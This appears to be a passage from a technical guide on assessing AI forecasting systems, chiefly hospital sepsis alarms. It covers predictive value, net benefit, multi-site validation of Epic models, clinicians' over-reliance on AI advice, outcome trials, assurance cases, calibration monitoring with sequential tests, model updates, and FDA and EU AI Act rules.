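The positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are right, is 40 out of 183, or about 22%. Most alarms are false because patients without sepsis outnumber those with it 19 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. On a ward where only 1% of patients develop sepsis, about 5% of the same system's alarms would be right. For half its alarms to be right at 5% prevalence, the system would need a specificity of about 96%.

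### Net benefit

A positive predictive value of 22% isn't necessarily bad. Whether it is acceptable depends on the harm that a false alarm does compared with the good that a true one does, and the threshold expresses that ratio. Net benefit combines the two in one number:

net benefit = (true alarms − false alarms × threshold odds) ÷ number of patients

*Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces the idea to Peirce, who weighed the benefit of each true alarm against the harm of each false one. At a threshold of 10%, the odds are 1 to 9, so nine false alarms cancel out one true alarm. The system in the table has a net benefit of 40 − 143 ÷ 9, or about 24 per 1,000 patients. This is as good as finding 24 patients with sepsis and raising no false alarms.

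The system has to beat two cheap alternatives, which are treating everyone and treating no one:

| Threshold | Follow the alarms | Treat everyone | Treat no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39 | 40 | 0 |
| 5% | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 24 | −56 | 0 |
| 25% | −8 | −267 | 0 |

*Net benefit per 1,000 patients*

Following the alarms is better than treating everyone or treating no one if the treatment threshold lies between 1.2% and 22%. These limits are the risk for a patient without an alarm (10 in 817) and the risk for a patient with one (40 in 183). If the threshold is below 1.2%, even patients without an alarm are worth treating. If it is above 22%, no patients are worth treating, including those with an alarm. A hospital can do this check in a minute with a vendor's published figures and its own prevalence.

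A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold. For a system that gives probabilities, the cut-off for acting moves with the threshold. In the prostate example, a prediction model has a higher net benefit than both alternatives except at thresholds below 2% or 3%, where biopsying every man is slightly better. At a threshold of 10%, using the model is equivalent to avoiding about 40 biopsies per 100 men without missing any aggressive cancers.

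Vickers and colleagues argue that users should choose the option with the highest net benefit even if its lead isn't statistically significant, just as a commuter should take the bus that is faster on average. This is convincing when switching takes no money or effort. But replacing an alarm system means retraining staff and changing routines, so a hospital has good reason to ask for clearer evidence.

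### The second Epic model in four health systems

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* provides real figures for such a calculation. It covers 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, each of which had adapted version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model to its own patients. To compare the sites, the researchers set the cut-off at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

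| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory Healthcare | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value, per visit | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per sepsis case in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Median warning time before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

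MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but a larger share of Oregon's alarms were correct because sepsis was more than three times as common there. The cut-offs also differed so much that a hospital using another's setting could miss many cases or overload its staff. The two sites with the lowest AUROC treated more complex patients, who more often developed sepsis later in their stay.

The developer advises against relying on scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available. This excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, and those patients never got a usable warning. The model still had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. Version 1 had failed a similar test in Michigan.

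Sepsis systems often have low positive predictive values. *Transforming sepsis management* (Papareddy, Jessurun Lobo and colleagues, 2025) lists about 27% for TREWS, a system tested in five hospitals, and 32% to 36% for a newer system in a small pilot. Performance also often varies between sites. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2026) pools 34 studies and reports an average AUROC of 0.913, but estimates that a model's AUROC in a new setting could be anywhere between 0.66 and 0.98. A hospital therefore still needs to run its own silent trial, even if a system did well elsewhere.

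### Counting patients or counting scores

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* evaluates version 2 both ways on 31,951 hospital stays near Boston, where the model ran silently and without local adaptation:

| | Per hospital stay | Per score |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Positive predictive value | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alarms per true alarm | 6 | 24 |

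The per-stay calculation used each patient's highest score. For patients with sepsis, it covered only the eight hours before sepsis began, so it left out any earlier false alarms. For the others, it covered the whole stay, but half of them left within five hours and had little time to set off an alarm. The per-score calculation checked every hour whether a high score in the previous two hours was followed by sepsis in the next eight.

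Whether to use figures per stay or per alarm depends on which one reflects how alarms take up staff time. If the first alarm puts a patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay, the figures per stay are a reasonable guide. If a nurse has to go to the bedside for every alarm, the hospital should plan for 24 wasted visits for every useful one.

Hospitals often silence repeat alarms for several hours. The multicentre study recommends this, and in its simulation an eight-hour silence greatly reduced the number of alarms. But in the Boston data, the same silence lowered the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm often silenced a later, correct one. A hospital could let the alarm sound again if the score rises well above its level at the dismissed alarm. It could test this rule on stored scores before using it.

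The Boston figures also suggest that one cut-off doesn't suit all ages. At a score of 25, the model caught 35% of sepsis cases among patients under 34 and 67% among those over 69. Alarms for the younger group were right more often (23% compared with 14%), so a lower cut-off for young patients would probably find more cases with an acceptable number of false alarms.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

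Net benefit is calculated as if people act on every alarm and on nothing else. In practice, they may over-rely on a forecast by following it when other evidence should have led them to a different decision, or under-rely on a good forecast by giving it too little weight. Over-reliance can lead a doctor to give antibiotics only because the alarm sounded, or to overlook sepsis because it didn't. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms often cause under-reliance, so staff who get many of them may ignore true alarms too.

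An assessor can't measure reliance by counting how often people agree with the system, since agreeing with a good forecast is sensible. A better way is to ask for people's own estimate before and after they see the forecast:

weight on the forecast = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (forecast − first estimate)

A nurse who first estimates a probability of 10%, sees a forecast of 40% and revises the estimate to 25% has given the forecast a weight of 0.5. Once the outcomes of enough cases are known, the assessor can calculate which weight would have produced the lowest Brier score. Nurses who use a weight of 0.5 rely on the system too little if the best weight is 0.8, and too much if it is 0.2.

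Most experiments use a simpler design, in which the researchers know the right answer and include some wrong advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with an AI's suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. In another experiment, by Gaube and colleagues, people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whether it was labeled as human or AI, so the problem isn't specific to AI.

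Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, compared wrong advice with no advice at all. They asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for real but anonymised patients with severe breathing problems. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination of the three. The clinicians first treated three patients without AI. For six more, one randomly chosen group saw all the AI's predictions, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong ones. These are the results for the conditions that the AI had mostly got wrong:

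| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

The loss of 12 percentage points applies only where the AI was wrong. If the AI were wrong in one case out of ten, the loss would reduce overall accuracy by 1.2 points, and a gain of 1.4 points in the other nine cases would more than offset it. An assessor therefore needs to test people both on wrong forecasts alone and on a realistic mix of right and wrong ones.

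### Which remedies work

Abstention, the safeguard described earlier for cases outside a system's tested range, can lead clinicians to miss needed treatments. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, withholding the AI's wrong predictions ended the excess of unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed 42% of the needed ones, compared with 31% without AI. They had confirmed beforehand that the abstention message was not a prediction either way, but many may still have read it as "probably not" or focused on the conditions with a visible prediction.

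A real system would probably do worse, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which forecasts to withhold. When a system withholds a forecast, it should therefore show which check is needed, with a message such as "no forecast: assess for pneumonia".

Asking people to record their own judgement before they see the forecast has better support. *Trusting the Tool* summarises earlier experiments in which doing so reduced over-reliance. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed patients better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they got its opinion before or after forming their own. Deciding first therefore need not cancel the AI's benefit. Recording that judgement also gives the assessor the first estimates needed to measure reliance. The method suits scheduled decisions, such as a flood office's morning briefing, but not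 an alarm about a patient nobody was thinking about.

Explanations have had mixed results. In an earlier experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, also described in *AI Consilium*, biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is much easier than solving the problem alone. For example, a sepsis alarm that points to a sudden fall in blood pressure could help because a nurse can measure the pressure again, but she could not check the alarm using a list of the ten variables with the largest weights.

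The threshold rule requires showing uncertainty, but this alone doesn't prevent over-reliance. The clinicians in the 2025 experiment saw a score from 0 to 100 for each condition, on a coloured scale from "unlikely" to "likely", and still followed the wrong predictions. Adding past results would make the display more informative, for example "of 200 patients with this score, 26 developed sepsis".

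Training people on a system's errors may help, but there is little evidence for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists accurate expectations of a system's performance among the possible remedies. In the 2025 experiment, clinicians who had used decision-support tools before regained their full accuracy when the AI abstained, and missed 2 percentage points more treatments than without AI, compared with 13 points more for clinicians who hadn't used such tools. But the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, so experience with the tools may not explain the difference.

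For planned decisions, recording one's own estimate before seeing the AI's forecast is the best choice. Training users takes few resources and is worth adding, ideally with real cases that the local system got wrong.

### Fluent rationales

Language-model forecasters usually provide a well-written explanation by default. A reader who finds the explanation convincing may become more confident without becoming more accurate. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent work on office tasks in which fluent help gave people a strong sense of understanding but led to the least learning. *AI Consilium* describes a study in which explanations made doctors agree more often with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained significant errors.

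*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared how physicians relied on OpenAI's o3, a model that shows its reasoning, and on an AI agent. The physicians preferred o3's reasoning in 265 cases, and in 58% of these they also said they would rely on its answer most. They trusted wrong answers from o3 67 times and distrusted right ones 37 times, compared with 49 and 5 times for the agent. Most of the improvement came from physicians distrusting right answers less often, and nearly all the remaining errors were over-reliance. Assessors should expect over-reliance to be the main error with other persuasive systems too, and check for it first.

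Doctors don't always gain from a capable language model either. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a later trial on treatment decisions, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer. GPT-4 and o3 are now far behind the best models, so newer ones may help more. But a more capable model can also write a more convincing argument for a wrong answer.

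These experiments tested diagnoses and treatments, so they provide only indirect evidence about forecasts of floods or wars. A rationale should help most when it contains facts that the reader can check, rather than only vague statements such as "tensions remain high". For instance, a reader who saw the Panama Canal's limit of 226 ships in the rationale could have corrected the forecasts that gave about even odds for more than 225.

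A ministry could test the effect on its own analysts:

1. Take settled questions that the analysts don't remember, including some on which the system did badly.
2. Have the analysts write down a probability for each.
3. Show them, at random, either the system's forecast alone or the forecast with its rationale, and ask for a final probability.
4. Compare the Brier scores of the two groups, and how far each moved towards the forecast when it was good and when it was bad.
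5. For some other questions, have the system write an equally fluent case for the opposite answer. If the analysts find it just as convincing, they are responding to the writing and not to the evidence.

### Trials that measured patients' outcomes

A correct alarm saves a life only if staff hadn't already recognised the problem, they act on the alarm, and faster treatment changes the outcome. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis and the system flags 40 of them. The staff had already recognised 25 of the 40. They act quickly on 10 of the other 15, and faster treatment saves one in twenty of those. The system then saves one life per 2,000 patients. If 1% of all patients would otherwise have died, the system lowers mortality to 0.95%. A trial would need about 600,000 patients in each group to detect this with 80% power, so a null result from a trial of 10,000 patients would be weak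 evidence that the system doesn't help.

This is partly why most trials measure whether care becomes faster. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) found only nine studies, six of them randomised, that compared AI systems in live use with other care. Care improved consistently; for instance, patients received antibiotics sooner. Four studies reported lower mortality, but three of those were not randomised. The only trial of a language model, the GPT-4 trial of diagnostic reasoning with 50 physicians, found no improvement.

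In one randomised trial of 598 emergency patients with sepsis, an AI system flagged the patient and notified a pharmacist. With these alerts, patients got antibiotics after 2.3 hours instead of 3.0, and spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital instead of 22.5. The benefit is substantial, but the trial took place in a single hospital. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a trial in Thailand that gave a machine-learning alert to some randomly chosen groups. With the alert, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% without it.

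Two larger randomised trials found fewer deaths. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a trial of 15,965 patients in which doctors received a warning if an AI system rated a patient's risk of death as high based on their heart tracing. Taj and colleagues report that the benefit was concentrated among the patients rated high-risk. This supports the result because the warnings were about those patients.

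The other trial tested CONCERN, which warns of any kind of deterioration, in 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients in units with the system died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the other units, a difference of one death per 250 patients. Earlier systems based on vital signs had produced mixed results. CONCERN's effect is surprisingly large for a warning score, so hospitals should want to see it repeated elsewhere before they rely on it.

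CONCERN also shows that a forecast can help even when it largely reflects what staff already suspect. It calculates its hourly score from how often and when nurses check on a patient, as Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains. The nurses are therefore already worried when the score rises, and the system makes their worry visible to the rest of the team. CONCERN is one of the few systems with randomised evidence of fewer deaths, so an assessor would have been wrong to reject it because its information came from the staff.

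Studies without randomisation are harder to interpret. NJBIZ's *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* reports that mortality among high-risk patients in 11 hospitals fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the hospitals introduced another Epic warning system. The odds of death fell by 24%, but by only 18% after adjusting for patients' risk, so the later patients seem to have been less ill. Other changes over the same period could explain part of the remaining fall. The main study of TREWS compared patients whose clinicians confirmed the alert promptly with patients whose clinicians didn't. Clinicians who respond quickly may also give better care in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the alert.

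Taj and colleagues conclude that the benefit seems to depend as much on who receives an alarm and what they do with it as on the model's accuracy. In one of their non-randomised studies, which covered 19 hospitals, specially assigned nurses reviewed the scores remotely, and mortality was 16% lower than in hospitals that did not yet have the system. In the sepsis trial with 598 patients, the alarm went to a pharmacist as well as the treating team. Both studies tested the model together with how staff handled its alarms, so their results can't show how much each contributed. A hospital that already trusts its model could test the effect of alarm handling by keeping the model the same and randomly assigning wards to send alarms either to a specially assigned remote nurse or straight to the treating doctor.

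## Building and maintaining the assurance case

Once the assessor has a record of forecasts, their scores and perhaps a trial of what staff do with the alarms, someone has to decide whether this evidence is enough to switch the system on. An assurance case sets out the reasons for that decision so that others can challenge them. It contains claims about the system, evidence for each claim, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. People tend to leave out the argument. But a silent trial from last winter supports a claim about next winter only if the patients, the data feed and the model stay much the same, and writing down these conditions shows the hospital what it has to monitor.

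Operators of offshore oil platforms and nuclear plants have written such cases for decades, and so has the military, though not always well. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people who wrote the case had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the case as paperwork. A useful case therefore names the most likely way each claim could be false, and someone who didn't write the case tries to show that the claim is false.

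### A compact case for a sepsis alarm

Suppose a hospital wants to use a sepsis model on its adult wards. Its main claim might read:

> Version 2.1 of the model is safe enough to use for sending a nurse to any adult ward patient whose forecast risk of sepsis within 12 hours reaches 10%, as long as nurses keep up their routine checks of vital signs.

This claim covers one version, one group of patients and one action. If the hospital also wanted to skip checks on patients with low scores, it would need a separate and much stronger case, because a missed patient would then have no other protection.

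| Claim | Evidence | Likeliest way it is false | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital recorded the forecasts before the outcomes. | log of the silent trial, with daily hashes held by an outsider | nights when the system was down are missing | extend the trial |
| The alarm comes before staff suspect sepsis. | scores from before the first culture, antibiotic or lactate order | the model reacts to doctors' orders | routine checks remain the first warning |
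| A forecast of 10% means 10% here. | calibration on local patients, with transplant patients checked separately | local patients are sicker than those in the training data | recalibrate, and rely on routine checks until then |
| It finds patients whom routine checks miss. | both methods scored on the same patients | the score repeats what the vital signs already show | routine checks alone |
| Patients do better when nurses see the alarm. | a trial that randomises wards | nurses are too busy to respond | send alarms to one dedicated nurse, or switch them off |
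| Staff notice when the system stops working. | monitoring records and a practice shutdown | a data feed fails at night without an error message | the screen shows "no forecast", and routine checks continue |

If the hospital is 95% sure of each of these six claims, and they are independent, it can be only 74% sure that all six are true. The fallbacks therefore matter as much as the evidence. Most of them depend on the routine checks, and would be lost together if nurses gradually dropped those checks because the alarm seemed reliable. The hospital should audit the routine checks as carefully as it audits the model. A flood office could use much the same table, with its physics-based model and duty hydrologist as the fallback.

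### Why evidence from other hospitals is not enough

Vendors usually offer test results from other hospitals as evidence of accuracy. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, compared such figures with independent tests. For the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, they pooled eleven results covering 922,754 patients and found an average AUROC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, based on three sites.

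A hospital can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount from every vendor's figure, because the gap varies between models. For Epic's deterioration index, which forecasts transfers to intensive care and deaths, the independent average was 0.79 and Epic's own figure was 0.80. For its forecast of missed appointments, the gap was about as large as for sepsis.

The average is also a poor guide to the result at any one hospital. Individual results for the sepsis model ranged from 0.54, hardly better than guessing, to 0.72. Statisticians call such variation heterogeneity and often report it as *I*², the share of the variation beyond what chance would produce. For the sepsis model, *I*² was 99.7%. This shows that the sites really differ, but not that they differ by much, because in studies of this size even tiny differences exceed chance. The range in which the next hospital's result should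 fall is more useful, and a rough calculation from the eleven results puts it at 0.50 to 0.79. Even that range may be too narrow, since nine of the results come from a single network and the other two from the University of Michigan.

The model did worst where sepsis was most common. Its AUROCs were 0.54 and 0.56 at two hospitals in the network with sepsis rates of about 12%. Its best AUROC was 0.72, at two hospitals with rates between 4% and 5%.

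Patel and colleagues suggest several reasons why Epic's figures were higher: a model that fitted its original data too closely, different patients, changes over time, and different alarm thresholds. The thresholds can't directly explain a gap in AUROC, which doesn't depend on them. The gap may also depend on which scores were counted. For the Michigan study by Kamran and colleagues, the pooled analysis used an AUROC of 0.62, which covers only scores from before patients met the sepsis criteria. The study's AUROC for all scores was 0.87. If Epic's tests included later scores, that explains part of the gap.

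Thresholds don't transfer well either. With the threshold set at a score of 6, 12% of alarms were correct in one Michigan study and 8% in the other, although the AUROCs were almost the same. Sepsis was less common in the second study (4.9% of patients instead of 6.6%), and that alone would have lowered the share of correct alarms from 12% to about 9%. A hospital's own figures can therefore change even if it keeps the same model and threshold.

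Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to run a model silently before using it, to budget for local validation and monitoring, and to consider adapting the model to their own patients. Epic recommends using at least 35,000 hospital or emergency visits to adapt version 2. The hospital needs additional patients to test the model. If 5% of patients develop sepsis, a test on 2,000 patients includes about 100 cases, enough to estimate the share of cases the model catches to within about 10 percentage points.

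A small hospital can combine its own result with those from other hospitals. Suppose its silent trial includes only 40 patients with sepsis and gives an AUROC of 0.75, with a margin of error of about 0.09. Combining this with the meta-analysis average of 0.65, and accounting for the spread between hospitals, gives a best estimate of about 0.72. The hospital can't use the meta-analysis this way for calibration, because most of the studies did not report it.

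### What to log and who can switch the system off

A good local trial shows that the system worked during the trial. To find out whether it still works, the hospital should log each forecast with:

- the exact version of the model and the time of the forecast;
- the information available to the model at that moment, including which inputs were missing;
- who saw the forecast and what they did;
- the outcome, and the rule that settled it.

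The hospital can use the inputs to run a new version on old cases. The actions help it tell a wrong forecast from a successful treatment, because the two look the same if it only compares forecasts with outcomes.

The hospital should also set limits before the system goes live, because afterwards there will always be a reason to wait another week. These limits are invented:

| What the hospital watches | Limit | What happens |
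|---|---|---|
| laboratory data | none received for 30 minutes | the screen shows "no forecast" and the nurse in charge gets a message |
| number of alarms | twice the daily average of the silent trial | the data team checks the inputs the same day |
| calibration | a sequential test reaches its limit | the safety lead suspends the alarm and investigates |
| serious harm linked to the alarm | one case | the safety lead decides within an hour whether to suspend the alarm |

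The first two limits don't require outcomes, so they can reveal a fault within hours. The kidney model that flagged every patient because of a new image format would have exceeded a limit on the number of alarms on its first day.

The nurse in charge of each shift should be able to switch the alarm off without asking anyone, but switching it back on should require further approval, such as a written decision by the safety lead. Neither the vendor nor the manager who chose the system is suited to making either decision. The hospital also needs to practise an unannounced shutdown at night to find out whether the fallback works.

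### When a deviation is too large to be chance

Suppose the system gives each of 200 patients a 30% risk of sepsis. If the forecasts are right, about 200 × 0.3 = 60 of them will develop it, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 6.5. If 80 develop it, that is about three standard deviations above the expected number. If the forecasts were right, 80 or more cases would occur in only about one such group in 600, so the forecasts are probably too low. When the forecasts differ between patients, the expected number of cases is the sum of the probabilities, and the variance is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over all the forecasts.

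The calculation assumes that patients' outcomes are independent. If a flu outbreak makes cases cluster enough to double the variance, the standard deviation is 9.2, and 80 events is only 2.2 standard deviations above the expected number. Effective treatment can explain fewer events than forecast but not more, so an excess is the clearer warning.

### Why daily checks need a different test

The figure of one in 600 applies only if the hospital checks once, after a number of patients that it chose beforehand. Most hospitals would rather check every day. If a hospital repeatedly applies the usual 5% significance test to its growing record, a perfectly calibrated system has a 19% chance of failing at least one of ten evenly spaced checks, and a 37% chance of failing at least one of a hundred. The system is certain to fail eventually if the checks never stop.

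If the hospital plans exactly ten checks, it can use a significance level of about 1% at each, which brings the total risk of a false alarm back to 5%. A sequential test is more flexible because it allows a check after every patient. One kind works like a bet against the forecasts:

1. The hospital opens an imaginary account with $1 and chooses an error that would worry it, for example a true risk of 40% when the system says 30%.
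2. Whenever a patient with a 30% forecast develops sepsis, it multiplies the balance by 0.40 ÷ 0.30, or 1.33.
3. Whenever such a patient doesn't, it multiplies the balance by 0.60 ÷ 0.70, or 0.86.
4. It investigates if the balance reaches $20.

If the forecasts are right, these bets are fair, because the average multiplier is 0.3 × 1.33 + 0.7 × 0.86 = 1. A gambler with fair bets has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20, however long he plays. The total risk of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, even if the hospital checks the balance after every patient for years. After 200 forecasts, the balance would be about one cent with 60 events, $1.10 with 70 and $92 with 80. If the true risk were 40% from the start, the account would take about 140 forecasts on average to reach $20.

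The account is slow to reveal a fault that starts late. After 200 good forecasts it holds about a cent, and at a true risk of 40% it would need more than 300 further forecasts to reach $20. The hospital can shorten this delay by resetting the balance to $1 whenever it falls below that, a method engineers call a CUSUM chart. By an approximate calculation, the reset account detects the same fault within about 100 forecasts. However, the 5% guarantee no longer holds, and the account raises a false alarm about once in every 1,000 forecasts. Resetting is still worthwhile for a system in daily use, because faults often begin with a change after launch and a false alarm leads only to an investigation.

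This version detects only forecasts that are too low. The hospital can run a second account for forecasts that are too high, though that account will also grow when treatment succeeds. In either account, the hospital should count each patient once, not every hourly score.

### When an update voids the evidence

A new version of the model can invalidate some of the evidence and leave the rest intact:

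| Change | Evidence that usually still holds | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| new display or wording | accuracy and calibration | how staff respond |
| new alarm threshold | calibration and AUROC | share of false alarms, workload, effect on patients |
| model retrained on newer data | how staff handle alarms, if the number and quality of alarms stay similar | accuracy and calibration, including for subgroups |
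| new laboratory machine or data format | tests that don't use the affected input | everything that depends on that input |
| supplier replaces the language model | the questions, baselines and outcome records | leakage checks, accuracy and calibration |

For a model trained on one outcome, the quickest check is to run the old and new versions on the same logged inputs. If they give identical forecasts, the old evidence still applies. If 150 of 5,000 patients cross the alarm threshold, a doctor can check whether those 150 changes make sense. The hospital should then run the new version silently alongside the old one before replacing it.

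In the United States, manufacturers can get advance permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for some changes. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer describes the planned changes, how it will develop and test them, and their possible effects. Once FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each. In the December 2024 version, FDA asks for a small number of specific changes, each with acceptance criteria fixed beforehand. Its examples include retraining on new data of the same kind, accepting images from other makes of scanner, and extending a device to a subgroup for which data had been lacking. A significant change outside the plan probably needs a new application.

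A hospital still needs its own test when the manufacturer has an authorised plan, because a retrained model can meet the manufacturer's criteria on average and still do worse at one site. The plan does make it easier to find out about changes, because FDA recommends that manufacturers tell users how they will learn of each update, for instance through a version history. The hospital can refer to that history in its assurance case and reopen the case whenever a new entry appears.

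Updates cause more trouble for language-model forecasters. Because of the risk of leakage, the user can't simply test the new model on old questions and has to wait for new outcomes. The supplier may replace the model again before enough have arrived, so the user may only ever have evidence about the previous model. For example, an office that asks ten questions a week collects 260 in six months, too few to detect a difference of 0.01 in the Brier score.

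The best remedy is for the office to keep a set of questions whose outcomes are not yet known, and to have both the old and new models answer all of them before the switch. If the answers hardly differ, much of the evidence about the old model probably applies to the new one. If they differ a lot, the office keeps the old model until the outcomes show which is better. This requires a contract that guarantees notice of changes and a few months in which both models remain available. The office can avoid the problem by downloading a model and running it itself, though that model may be less accurate and its knowledge will slowly go out of date.

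### What the rules require

None of the main texts makes a prospective test a general condition for using a forecaster. The US FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which medical software the agency regulates as a device. The EU's AI Act covers systems it classes as high-risk. TRIPOD+AI (2024) is a 27-item checklist for reporting studies of medical prediction models, and PROBAST+AI (2025) is a set of questions for judging how trustworthy and relevant such studies are. Weather services have no comparable law for AI models, but WP-MIP, the international comparison of weather models, is developing methods for testing them.

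| Text | Binding? | Prospective test or backtest? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA on decision-support software | no, but it interprets a law | does not specify |
| FDA on planned changes | no, but an authorised plan is | independent test data, generally from sites not used for training; they need not be prospective |
| EU AI Act | yes | tests before sale against criteria set in advance, which can use past data; monitoring after sale |
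| TRIPOD+AI | only if a journal or funder requires it | either, if the authors describe the data and their dates |
| PROBAST+AI | no | either, if the data suit the purpose |
| WP-MIP protocol | no | backtest |

Under the FDA guidance, software that warns staff of sepsis is a device. Some software is exempt from regulation because doctors can review the reasons for its advice and need not rely on it, but FDA considers this unrealistic when a decision is urgent. Urgency also increases over-reliance (automation bias). The time horizon of a forecast can therefore determine whether FDA enforces its device rules. It does not intend to enforce them for a program that forecasts heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it does intend to if the program forecasts such an event within 24 hours.

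The guidance also says unregulated software should disclose certain information, including which patients were in the development data, the results of validation studies, the groups for whom performance is untested or highly variable, and when a particular patient's data are missing or corrupted. A hospital can demand the same disclosures from any vendor. A vendor could make all of them without having run a prospective study, and the HealthDay analysis showed that few cleared AI devices have a registered one.

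The AI Act requires high-risk systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy throughout their life, but it doesn't set a numerical threshold. Developers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy (Article 15). They must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard its output and stop it (Article 14). Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to competent people and keep the automatic logs for at least six months. Six months is too short for calibration checks on rare events, so a hospital should keep the logs longer.

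A sepsis alarm will generally count as high-risk under the EU AI Act if it is a medical device that needs outside certification. A public flood forecast often will not, unless it serves as a safety component of something like a water supply. The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment that entered into force that month postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

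TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI help a hospital assess a vendor's studies, but a study can meet their criteria and still not measure what the hospital needs to know. Patel and colleagues used the original PROBAST tool and found no serious risk of bias in any of the sepsis studies. In one of these, by Kamran and colleagues, the AUROC depended heavily on which scores were counted. The hospital still has to find the figure that matches its own use.

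For WP-MIP, McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues collected 2024 forecasts started three days apart, so that the 122 cases would be largely independent. They chose that year because many AI models were trained on data up to 2022, with some later fine-tuning. To avoid favouring any centre's model, they compare each forecast with reconstructions of the weather from five centres.

They regard good results on the standard scores as necessary but not sufficient. For example, the Chinese weather service's AI model had the smallest temperature errors beyond seven days, but it achieved this by smoothing away details that are hard to predict. Further tests will therefore check whether forecasts are physically possible, since some AI models have predicted negative rainfall. Working meteorologists will also rate rainfall forecasts without knowing which model produced them.

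McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues expect newer models to train on data from 2024, which will soon make this backtest much less useful. They have not yet decided what should replace it. For a single weather service, the obvious replacement is to run the AI model alongside the existing one and score both against the weather that follows. ECMWF published experimental forecasts from its AI model for more than a year before making it operational in February 2025, and it kept the physics-based model running.
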